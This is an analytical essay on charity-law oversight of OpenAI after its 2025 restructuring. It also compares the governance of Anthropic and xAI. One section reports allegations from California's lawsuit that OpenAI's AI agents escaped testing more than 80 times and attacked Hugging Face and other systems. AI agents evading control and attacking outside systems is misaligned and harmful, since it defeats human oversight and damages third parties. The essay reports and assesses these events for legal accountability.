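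Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told CalMatters that the deal gave the committee a "pretty active role", but that the committee's value would depend on who served on it and how close they were to OpenAI. Not for Private Gain doubted that part-time directors could oversee thousands of employees without their own staff. It also pointed out that the Foundation's warrant pays out only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold. The Foundation could therefore lose a great deal of money if it decides to delay a risky product.

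All the OpenAI Foundation's directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Paragraph 14 requires that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. The Foundation had nine directors, so these two could object but could not outvote the other seven. Pennsylvania's 2002 agreement with the Hershey trustees went much further and barred all the trustees from the boards of companies the trust controlled.

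Paragraph 15 requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the company's board decide who qualifies. Obsolete reported that watchdog groups had identified possible conflicts for three directors whom OpenAI counted as independent, because their businesses were OpenAI's customers or might profit from its growth. Without those three and Sam Altman, who is an employee, only four of the company's eight directors would qualify, one short of a majority. Paragraph 21 requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training in their duties, partly from the company's chief compliance officer. New York also sent three of the Trump Foundation's directors for training, but it closed the foundation too.

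Paragraph 18 requires senior executives to be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee to be available twice a year. The company must also publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission. In the Bishop Estate case, court-appointed masters reviewed the trustees' accounts, and their work helped the attorney general build her case. Bonta has no equivalent source inside OpenAI and will get most of his information from the people he is supervising.

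Paragraph 19 resembles the notice order in the Hershey case, but it sets a fixed period. The Foundation must tell the attorney general at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a serious loss of its own rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The period does not begin until the notice includes all the material facts. An attorney general who objects still has to go to court. In Pennsylvania, Mike Fisher got his injunction 12 days after asking for it, so 21 days should be enough for an office that prepares quickly.

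Paragraph 20 lets the attorney general hire experts to examine such a transaction and charge the Foundation for reasonable costs. This is an improvement for an office that once had ten lawyers to supervise all of California's charities. But the Foundation pays rather than the company, and the paragraph does not cover experts to judge whether a new model is safe.

The promise to keep both headquarters in California has the least to do with charity law. The memorandum's preamble mentions thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in benefits to the state's economy, and *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists the promise among Bonta's achievements. Executives had reportedly discussed leaving the state if officials blocked the restructuring, though Altman said he had assured Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave. There is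 no evidence that Bonta accepted weaker safety terms to keep the jobs. Still, under the reasoning in *Holt*, a benefit to California's economy could not have justified a change that harmed the charity's purpose.

### A contract without a judge

In return, Bonta agreed in paragraph 22 not to object to the restructuring. His promise depends on OpenAI having given him all the material facts, and he states in paragraph 28 that he relied solely on OpenAI's information and assurances. The judge in the Barnes case criticised Pennsylvania's attorney general for backing the trustees without testing their evidence. Bonta's office investigated for much longer, but the memorandum contains no findings, so an outsider cannot tell what the office checked. If OpenAI turned out to have hidden something important, the state could argue that its promise no longer held, but by then investors would have paid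 billions of dollars for shares in the new company.

The memorandum is a contract, not a court order, and it provides for no monitor and states no penalty. The San Francisco Superior Court decides disputes over it, but the attorney general would have to start a case there. The attorney general in the Cooper Union case could have gone back to the judge who approved the settlement, and anyone who defies a court order risks punishment for contempt. The memorandum has the advantage of lasting until both sides agree in writing to end it, whereas the Cooper Union decree expired before the trustees had carried out their plan.

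A contract is also easier to enforce than a general duty. To show that directors had been disloyal to OpenAI's mission, an attorney general would have to argue about their motives and about what benefits humanity. He could show that the Foundation had missed a 21-day deadline just by checking the dates. But enforcing the vaguer promises, such as the one to continue reducing risks to teenagers, would still involve arguments about judgement. Bonta also reserved all his rights, so he can still sue under ordinary charity law.

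The only parties to the contract are the attorney general and the nonprofit, although many of its terms describe what the company must do. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, LLC, one of the operating companies, signed for the nonprofit. This may have been proper, but it meant that a lawyer for the business signed the nonprofit's promise to supervise that business.

Jennings issued Delaware's document, a "Statement of No Objection", on 28 October. Delaware Office of the Governor's *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025) uses the word "settlement", but the state had not sued. The commitments listed in Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) closely match California's but omit the promise about headquarters. Jennings had hired outside lawyers and her own financial adviser,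 the investment bank Moelis, so she did not have to depend on OpenAI's advisers to judge whether the terms were fair.

Jennings's decision may matter more than Bonta's in a future lawsuit because Delaware law governs the directors' duties. In *Oberly*, the Delaware Supreme Court treated an attorney general's failure to challenge a deal as a kind of approval. If one of her successors tried to reopen the October exchange, OpenAI would cite Jennings's statement. The statement would be a much weaker defence if directors later neglected the mission, and Jennings has said that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

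### How the critics judged the result

In November 2025 Not for Private Gain compared OpenAI's old structure, the plan of December 2024 and the final terms. It called the final terms "a substantial improvement" on the plan, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

| Safeguard | 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
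| Nonprofit controls the business | Yes, including its management | No | Approves safety decisions; appoints and can remove directors |
| Attorneys general can oversee the business | Yes, through the nonprofit | No | Through the Foundation's powers and the agreed terms |
| Most directors must be independent | Yes | No requirement | Yes |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to stop competing and assist a safer rival | Yes | Not by default | Yes, but not in the company's certificate |

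*Simplified from Not for Private Gain's assessment.*

The group was most concerned about the loss of control over AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could have chosen not to sell AGI at all. The new terms ended that exclusion.

Comparing the outcome with the December plan is generous to the attorneys general, because OpenAI had abandoned that plan by May. The letter of 15 May already offered the power to appoint and remove directors, and a veto over a sale or a change of mission. The clearest later gain was the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety questions. Under the letter, they would have had to balance three interests. The promises about separate directors, notice and regular meetings were also missing from the letter. The attorneys general made these useful gains without suing, but they left the same people in charge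 of both the charity and the company.

Those who wanted the deal blocked objected to its conflicts of interest. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told CalMatters there were "a bazillion" of them, and she feared that other startups would copy OpenAI, using a charity's tax advantages until they were ready to make money. Public Citizen had asked the attorneys general to dissolve the nonprofit, which it considered a rubber stamp for the business.

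Public Citizen also warned that nonprofit control could make OpenAI's managers less accountable. If the Foundation's board is loyal to the managers, neither the public nor the investors can easily replace the board or the managers. The Financial Times had reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against Musk's takeover bid. Such rights can protect the mission or the management, depending on who sits on the Foundation's board.

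Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the officials could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). "Hastily" seems inaccurate because the review took more than a year, but Musk's own lawsuit was still months from trial.

Obsolete overstated the law when it argued that OpenAI could restructure only if it showed that doing so would advance the mission better than the existing structure. On that view, two elected officials made a political choice to let a powerful company proceed, and politics may well have influenced them. New York's statute did require the Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital to show that its sale would promote its purposes. But in Delaware, under *Oberly*, the directors would have had to justify the deal only if they had a personal interest in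 it. Otherwise, the attorney general would have had the burden of proof. A lawsuit against OpenAI might therefore have depended on whether directors whose companies did business with it counted as independent. The attorneys general settled without asking a judge to decide that question.

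## How the OpenAI agreement has been enforced since October 2025

Bonta and Jennings settled with OpenAI instead of going to court, in exchange for promises that someone now has to monitor. In the first year, OpenAI kept its promise about separate directors, which had the clearest deadline. Critics accused its leaders of conflicts of interest that the agreement did little to prevent. Bonta did sue OpenAI in November 2026, but under laws that apply to any business.

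### Separate directors

The memorandum gave the OpenAI Foundation until 27 October 2026 to have a second director who did not also sit on the company's board. On 9 September the Foundation announced that it had appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021. He joined the Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also advises the federal government's centre for AI standards, where he will now stay out of all model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI.

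EyesOnOpenAI, the critics' coalition, marked the agreement's first anniversary with its *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), which concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement but not its intent. When the agreement took effect, one of the Foundation's nine directors did not sit on the company's board. Now two of eleven do not, but the number who sit on both boards has also risen, from eight to nine. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards in July 2026 as OpenAI prepared for a stock market listing. A majority of the Foundation's board is six, so the two directors who sit only on that board, Christiano and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, would need the votes of four shared directors to, for example, dismiss a director of the company.

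The coalition also suspected that OpenAI made the appointment for publicity, during an uproar over its safety. That may be so, but the memorandum required only that the new director be separate, so the Foundation could have chosen somebody with no knowledge of AI safety instead of Christiano, a critic of the whole industry. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of humans losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and wrote that AI developers, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level.

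Christiano added that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders cannot easily judge his committee that way, because the memorandum does not require it to publish its decisions.

### The word "safety" in the mission

The *OpenAI Report Card* also says that OpenAI "quietly removed" safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. The mission summary on OpenAI's tax return no longer includes the word, though earlier versions used the phrase "safely benefits humanity" to describe the AI. The OpenAI Foundation now describes its mission as ensuring that "artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", but the nonprofit's amended articles already used that wording when Not for Private Gain quoted them in April 2025, six months before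 the restructuring.

On the known facts, deleting the word did not break the agreement. The promise to California concerns the mission in the company's certificate of incorporation, and a shorter summary on a tax return does not amend that certificate. The summary also does not change the memorandum's separate rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions.

An attorney general could still use OpenAI's earlier tax returns in court to argue that its purpose includes safety. Judge Kaus treated Queen of Angels' statements to the tax authorities as evidence of its purpose, and later edits would not remove OpenAI's returns from the record. In their September 2025 letter, Bonta and Jennings had already taken the view that OpenAI's purpose includes safety, and they added that safe deployment "will be required and enforced by our respective offices", as quoted in Value The Markets' *Attorneys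 general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*.

The coalition's complaint about staffing is harder to assess. The coalition says that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since dropping the word, but it also dates the closures to a period of roughly two years, so at least some came before the agreement. Closing a team does not necessarily break any of the promises about directors, but it could make the Safety and Security Committee less effective, because part-time directors depend on such teams to tell them what is going wrong.

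### Business with companies that OpenAI's leaders own

About two months after signing the memorandum, OpenAI agreed to buy $20 billion of computing from Cerebras, a chip company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all owned shares in Cerebras. In late May 2026 the coalition EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to investigate these ties, Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*. It wanted him to obtain the documents, find out whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office, and confirm that the current structure provides enough oversight.

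The coalition relied on section 5233 of California's Corporations Code, which covers deals in which a charity's director has a material financial interest. Such a deal can stand if it was fair to the charity and the disinterested directors approved it knowing the facts, after checking whether better terms were available. Altman and D'Angelo are directors of the Foundation, but Brockman is not. The section applies to a charity's own transactions, and OpenAI's business made this purchase, so a court would first have to decide whether a charity's directors can avoid the rule by dealing through a company that the charity controls.

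If section 5233 does apply, the important evidence would show who approved the Cerebras contract and whether they compared Cerebras with other suppliers. The lack of such a comparison for her insurance contract counted against Adelphi's chair. Russell's article includes no reply from OpenAI, and it is not publicly clear how the board handled the contract.

The *OpenAI Report Card* lists other conflicts that came to light in the *Musk v. Altman* litigation. Altman owns about $1.7 billion of Helion, an energy company that has been negotiating to sell power to OpenAI. That is most of the $2 billion or more he holds in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, also runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. The coalition calls this "a pattern of self-dealing", which goes further than the evidence. A negotiation with Helion is not yet a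 deal, and a director who discloses an interest and stays out of the decision may have done nothing wrong. But a board with this many outside interests needs enough disinterested directors to make the decisions, and the memorandum lets the company's board decide who counts as independent.

The memorandum's 21-day notice rule does not cover contracts like these, so OpenAI could sign a $20 billion contract with a company partly owned by its chief executive without telling the state first. The Hershey trustees, by contrast, had to report any property deal above $250,000.

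The Cerebras contract could still affect the agreement, because Bonta's promise not to object depended on full disclosure. If directors knew in October 2025 that such a large deal was close, and knew who would benefit, he could argue that they should have told him, though the contract's date does not show when negotiations began. In an earlier letter that May, described by the Economic Security Project, the coalition had already asked Bonta to check whether OpenAI was keeping to the memorandum. The coalition cited text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives, and said they raised the question of whether Microsoft had chosen OpenAI's board.

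The House Oversight Committee has also opened an investigation into the conflicts, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI lists its shares.

### The safety committee and the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software for other developers. The attack arose from internal testing. The OpenAI Foundation describes the Safety and Security Committee's remit as safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI", which includes internal testing.

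There is no public evidence that the committee has used its power to stop a release or a test. It has the final say on new models, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article. The article also reports that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by early September, and that OpenAI did not answer a question about his view of them. OpenAI had released a new model, Astra, the week before. Outsiders cannot tell whether the committee examined Astra closely and approved it, asked for changes first, or did little.

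On 25 September, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models, and the pause ended on 1 October, according to the account of California's complaint in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). That account describes the pause as OpenAI's and does not mention the committee. The six-day pause could be a sign that the Foundation's oversight was working, but only if the Foundation played a part in it.

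California alleges that OpenAI did not monitor its models as continuously as its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required. If that is true, the committee may not have known, which would call for better reporting. It may have known and accepted the risk, which would call for different directors. Or it may have ordered changes that the company did not make, which would cast doubt on whether the Foundation controls the company at all. Cooper Union's decree required minutes that recorded the monitor's advice, and similar records at OpenAI would help an investigator determine which of these happened.

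### The states respond

State officials were already investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT. Florida sued the company and Altman in June 2026, alleging among other things that ChatGPT endangered minors (ABA Journal, *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*). The same month, 42 attorneys general opened a joint investigation that covered user data and the treatment of children (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). OpenAI said it would cooperate. The attack on Hugging Face gave officials a different concern, because the victim was not using an OpenAI product.

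| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Action | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August | 15 states, led by Iowa | Letter of demands | Consumer protection and data privacy laws |
| 20 August | Alabama | Subpoena | State law on deceptive trade practices |
| 30 September | California | Subpoena | Not clear |
| 14 October | Federal Trade Commission | Demands for documents from OpenAI and Anthropic | Federal consumer protection law |
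| Reported 2 November | Delaware | Subpoena | Not clear |
| 16 November | California | Lawsuit | Unfair competition and public nuisance |

The 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the kind of testing that led to the attack until it could show that it could test safely. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, lists the states that signed. The list does not include California or Delaware, the two states with an agreement to enforce. The states that signed did not need an agreement to make their demands.

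Alabama followed with a subpoena containing 16 requests. It asked OpenAI to identify everyone who had ever raised a safety concern about any model test, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. It also requested material on the oversight of safety testing, including any concerns that such oversight was missing. The subpoena covers the Foundation and its board members (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026), so Alabama was using a consumer statute to ask about the charity's supervision of the company. OpenAI could object that none of the requests mentions consumers in Alabama. The company told reporters that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would give the authorities a technical report.

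Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. He served his subpoena on September 30 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The memorandum already entitled his office to meet OpenAI's senior executives every quarter, but that right does not compel anyone to hand over documents.

Delaware's subpoena could be the most important for charity law because Delaware law governs the directors' duties. Baker (2026) reported the subpoena in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, a year after Jennings approved the restructuring. It is not clear whether she relied on her authority over charities or on consumer protection law. A charity investigation would examine what the Foundation's directors knew about the testing and what they did about it, whereas a consumer investigation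 would focus on what OpenAI told the public.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. In his announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), he accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without enough safeguards.

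The first claim falls under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its tests, then missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. A judge can decide this by comparing what OpenAI said with what it did, using OpenAI's own policy as a standard. That is much easier than deciding what would benefit humanity.

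Bonta also alleges a public nuisance, which in California is a condition that harms or obstructs an entire community or a considerable number of people. The Hugging Face attack is over, so OpenAI could argue that there is no condition left to abate, or end. The state says the danger continues. It says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and it lists attacks on other organisations' systems and on OpenAI's own.

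The state wants an injunction, the surrender of improper gains (called disgorgement), abatement of the nuisance, and civil penalties of up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The size of the penalties depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control once, each defendant would owe

80 × $2,500 = $200,000.

If a court counted every person OpenAI misled, and there were a million, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. An injunction may matter more than the money, because a judge could set conditions for testing and punish OpenAI for contempt if it broke them. Nobody can do that under the memorandum alone.

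The state also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and answered the subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI had told the state about the 80 incidents, so it had not hidden everything, and companies often dispute how much a subpoena requires. But if the state's account is right, Bonta had good reason to regret relying solely on OpenAI's information and assurances when he agreed to the restructuring.

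OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He said the company took such incidents seriously and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The Federal Trade Commission's decision to question Anthropic about safety incidents gives his first point some support. But other labs' failures would not make OpenAI's statements about its own testing true, and a general assurance of cooperation does not address the complaint about the subpoenas.

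### Why California did not rely on charity law

As Bonta has presented it, the case against OpenAI does not depend on a charity controlling the company. The complaint's caption cites only the unfair-competition and nuisance statutes. In the introduction, Bonta calls OpenAI "a leading artificial intelligence business" and argues that it has the same responsibilities as any other. The first lawyer listed under his name, Nicklas Akers, has headed the office's consumer protection section. At a press conference quoted by Barmann, Bonta compared AI to cars and toys: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards."

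Bonta and Jennings wrote in September 2025 that charity law bears on safety, and Bonta may use it later. The Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other laws, and Bonta reserved all his rights when he signed the memorandum. His reasons for starting with the two statutes can only be inferred.

The most likely reason is that they require less proof about the directors. To show that the Foundation's board had breached its duties, Bonta would have to overcome the business judgment rule. He would need to know what the directors heard about the testing and how they responded, and he says OpenAI is withholding information. He can sue over a misleading statement or a public danger without first learning what the directors heard or did.

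Most of the memorandum's precise terms would not have helped Bonta either. The Foundation had appointed its second separate director, and the attack was not an event that required notice. His best argument would probably have been that the company's directors broke the mission-only rule by considering profit when they decided how to test dangerous models, but he would again have needed evidence about their deliberations. The memorandum is also a contract with the nonprofit alone, whereas the two statutes let him sue the company directly.

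Bonta may also have wanted to avoid a trial about his own agreement. In October 2025 he said its concessions ensured that "safety will be prioritized". Thirteen months later he wrote in his newsletter that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", as reported in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). If he had based a claim on the agreement, OpenAI's lawyers could have asked what his office had checked before he signed. However, there is no evidence that this influenced him, and suing the Foundation was an odd choice if he wanted to keep the agreement out of court.

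The caption also omits California's SB 53, a law written for AI companies. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer breaks its own published safety framework, which is close to what Bonta alleges. This omission suggests that he preferred familiar statutes, rather than that he saw a particular flaw in charity law.

The choice affects what California can win. An injunction could make OpenAI monitor its models properly, but the state has not publicly asked for different directors or a more independent safety committee. Even if the Foundation failed to supervise the company, the same people could keep supervising it after California won. Bonta would have a stronger case for removing them if the documents showed that they knew about the problems and did nothing.

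Suing the Foundation also puts both sides in an awkward position. Bonta is responsible for protecting its charitable assets, but any penalty it pays will come out of them. In the Trump Foundation's case, by contrast, the founder paid the damages himself. The OpenAI Foundation could deny responsibility for tests that the company ran, but OpenAI persuaded two states to accept the restructuring by promising that the Foundation would remain in control. The complaint also quotes a warning about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" that it attributes to current and former OpenAI employees, and the same words appear in Christiano's statement on joining the Foundation's board.

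Defendants in California usually have 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before mid-December 2026.

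## AI labs that no charity controls

Anthropic's stated purpose, to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", sounds much like OpenAI's. Yet no attorney general supervises how its directors pursue that purpose, because no charity controls the company.

An attorney general's power over charities depends on someone having dedicated property to a public purpose, as OpenAI's founders did in 2015. A company with stockholders has not dedicated its property in this way, whatever its certificate of incorporation promises, and Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* treats companies like Anthropic as for-profit. If Anthropic's directors neglected its mission in order to make more money, they might violate that statute, but they would not be diverting charitable assets.

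Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports that the company has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a "public benefit" fund and that its founders have promised to donate 80% of their wealth. At the $1.5 trillion valuation in Associated Press' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), 5% would be worth $75 billion. If the stock went to a charity, an attorney general could check how the charity spent the money, but a 5% stake would not let the charity choose Anthropic's directors.

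### Delaware's balancing rule

Delaware has allowed public benefit corporations since 2013. The statute requires their directors to balance profit against the stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects, but does not specify how much weight to give each. A director meets this requirement if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

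Under that test, a board could release a model that most safety researchers thought dangerous, as long as it had studied the question and a sensible person could agree with its decision. It could also hold the model back at great cost to investors, and supporters of the form mainly value this freedom. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, told Ortutay that Twitter's directors could not lawfully have refused Elon Musk's very high offer in 2022 merely because they distrusted him. He said a public benefit charter is meant to avoid that situation.

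The public cannot enforce the balance. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to a person just because that person has an interest in the public benefit, and only stockholders can sue. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

The lower threshold became available at Anthropic when its shares were listed in November 2026. Anthropic (2026) priced them at $83 each. At that price, a 2% stake would have cost

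2% × $1.5 trillion = $30 billion,

while the $2 million threshold required only

$2,000,000 ÷ $83 = about 24,100 shares.

Two hundred people with $10,000 each could reach the threshold, as could a single public pension fund. But the fund's trustees would have to explain to pensioners why they wanted a company the fund invested in to put less weight on profit.

Winning would be much harder than qualifying to sue, because the test is so lenient. Even a successful plaintiff might get no damages, because Delaware lets companies exempt directors from paying for careless decisions, though not for disloyal ones or those made in bad faith. Under the statute, if directors have no conflict of interest, failing to strike the balance counts as disloyalty or bad faith only if the company's certificate of incorporation provides for this. An injunction would therefore usually be the most useful remedy.

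Delaware's courts have rarely had to apply the balancing rule, so nobody knows how strictly they would read it. Stockholders may also struggle to find evidence. The company must report to them on its public benefit at least every two years, but it chooses its own objectives and measures and need not publish the report.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's leaders thought that benefit-corporation status was too weak by itself. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the rights to elect, remove and sue directors "belong exclusively to the stockholders", so directors have a reason to favour them. In 2023 the company therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds special Class T shares. These shares have almost no financial value but let the trust elect and remove some of the directors.

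Anthropic's trust started with the right to fill one of five board seats and can now fill four of seven (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Its trustees own no stock in the company. When Anthropic announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, it said the trustees provide "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI" (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, including Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting the company.

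The right to fill four seats has not always given the trust a majority. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in late October, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Because the trust had not filled the seat, the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other stockholders for about five months, and the trust's directors could not outvote the others. Under the certificate in force in early October, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would usually have broken a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops.

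Anthropic's founders and employees gained special votes when the company went public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares, gives a company owned by the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, enough to elect the other three directors. Other employees receive shares that vote only on limited matters.

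One of those matters concerns a designated seat among the trust's four. According to 凤凰网, if the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and let employees decide. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, is joining that committee. If the employees kept a director whom the trust wanted to dismiss, and that director sided with the three elected by the founders, those four would be a majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

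An employee vote could protect the mission if the trustees chose badly, because the staff know the company's work better than part-time trustees do. But Anthropic's employees own shares in the company, and they might resist a trust that tried to disrupt it, just as OpenAI's employees resisted the board's dismissal of Sam Altman.

### Who can change the trust or enforce it

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the trust, describes several ways to amend it. The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change. Until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, the trustees and the directors could also agree on one. As a "failsafe" against the trustees, a large enough majority of stockholders can amend the trust without them, and the required majority rises over time. Neither this paper nor Anthropic's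 own 2023 account states the size of that majority.

The size matters even more now that the founders hold 50.1% of the general votes. If those votes count under the failsafe, other stockholders cannot use it without the founders. With a threshold of 75%, for example, the founders would need

(75% − 50.1%) ÷ 49.9% = about 50%

of the remaining votes to change the trust against the trustees' wishes. The trust would then be well protected from outside investors but less so from the people who run the company.

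loops found no such override in the certificate of incorporation before the share sale. It allowed the trust's special shares to become ordinary ones only with the trust's consent, so the failsafe had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October. The later securities filing also plans for a time when the special shares no longer exist, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", as KSL quotes it. If someone not bound by the mission obtained them, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the certificate's public benefit provisions.

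Anthropic's trustees must use their powers to help the company balance profit with its mission, but no public official enforces this duty. Anthropic set up the trust under a Delaware statute for noncharitable purpose trusts, which lets the founding document name who may enforce the trust. Morley and colleagues report that this trust's enforcers are the company and groups of stockholders who have owned enough of its stock for long enough.

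If the trustees failed to replace directors who ignored safety, only the company those directors ran and investors who might be profiting could take the trustees to court. This makes the arrangement poor at correcting timid trustees and better suited to restraining trustees who neglect the stockholders. An attorney general could argue that a trust meant to benefit humanity is charitable whatever its drafters called it, but the trust's purpose also includes the stockholders' financial interests, and a charitable trust cannot serve private owners.

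The trustees can ask the company for information, although it may withhold material to protect customers' confidentiality or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. The company must also give them advance notice of certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an earlier version of the certificate gave them five calendar days to respond to a sale of half or more of the voting power. California gets at least 21 days to respond to a change of control at OpenAI.

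It is less clear who at Anthropic could stop a dangerous release. The company's board has a safety and risk committee, but Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board. OpenAI has a mission-only rule for safety decisions and gives a committee written power to halt a release. Anthropic (2023) did not expect the trust to intervene in everyday decisions, but meant it to ensure that the company's leaders had reasons to examine future models carefully. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety.

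### The dispute over pausing

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause AI development unilaterally. On 18 November, the day the company priced its shares, a statement organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development.

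Anthropic has long argued that it cannot make AI safer by falling behind. In its 2023 account of the trust, it said that its safety research depends on building the most advanced models, which commercial success helps pay for. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts outside evaluators working inside the company in its securities filing, but treats slowing down as something the whole industry must do. He also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve self-improving AI. That reading gives some support to the critics' main accusation.

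If Anthropic were a charity, an attorney general could demand the board's records and ask whether the directors changed the policy for the mission or for money. The directors would probably still win in court, because judges defer to directors who honestly believe that pausing alone would only help less careful competitors. But the attorney general, who has no financial interest in the company, could have tested whether they honestly believed it.

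Even the new stockholders would have difficulty challenging the February decision. They would probably have to sue on the company's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit. Delaware generally requires plaintiffs in such suits to have owned shares when the disputed decision was made, and people who first bought shares in November owned none in February.

### xAI and the freedom to drop a mission

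Elon Musk set up the AI company xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation. It gave up that status in 2024, the year he sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. SpaceX, his rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. A lawsuit filed that November names SpaceX's AI companies as SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC and SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. Neither name includes the letters "PBC", which suggests they are ordinary companies, although Delaware lets a benefit corporation omit them.

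Musk may have been consistent, because he accused OpenAI of taking property that donors had given to a charity, whereas xAI's money came from investors who expected a return. But xAI's change shows that a company's declared mission is much less permanent than a charity's. The directors of Queen of Angels could not put the hospital's assets to another use just by voting to do so.

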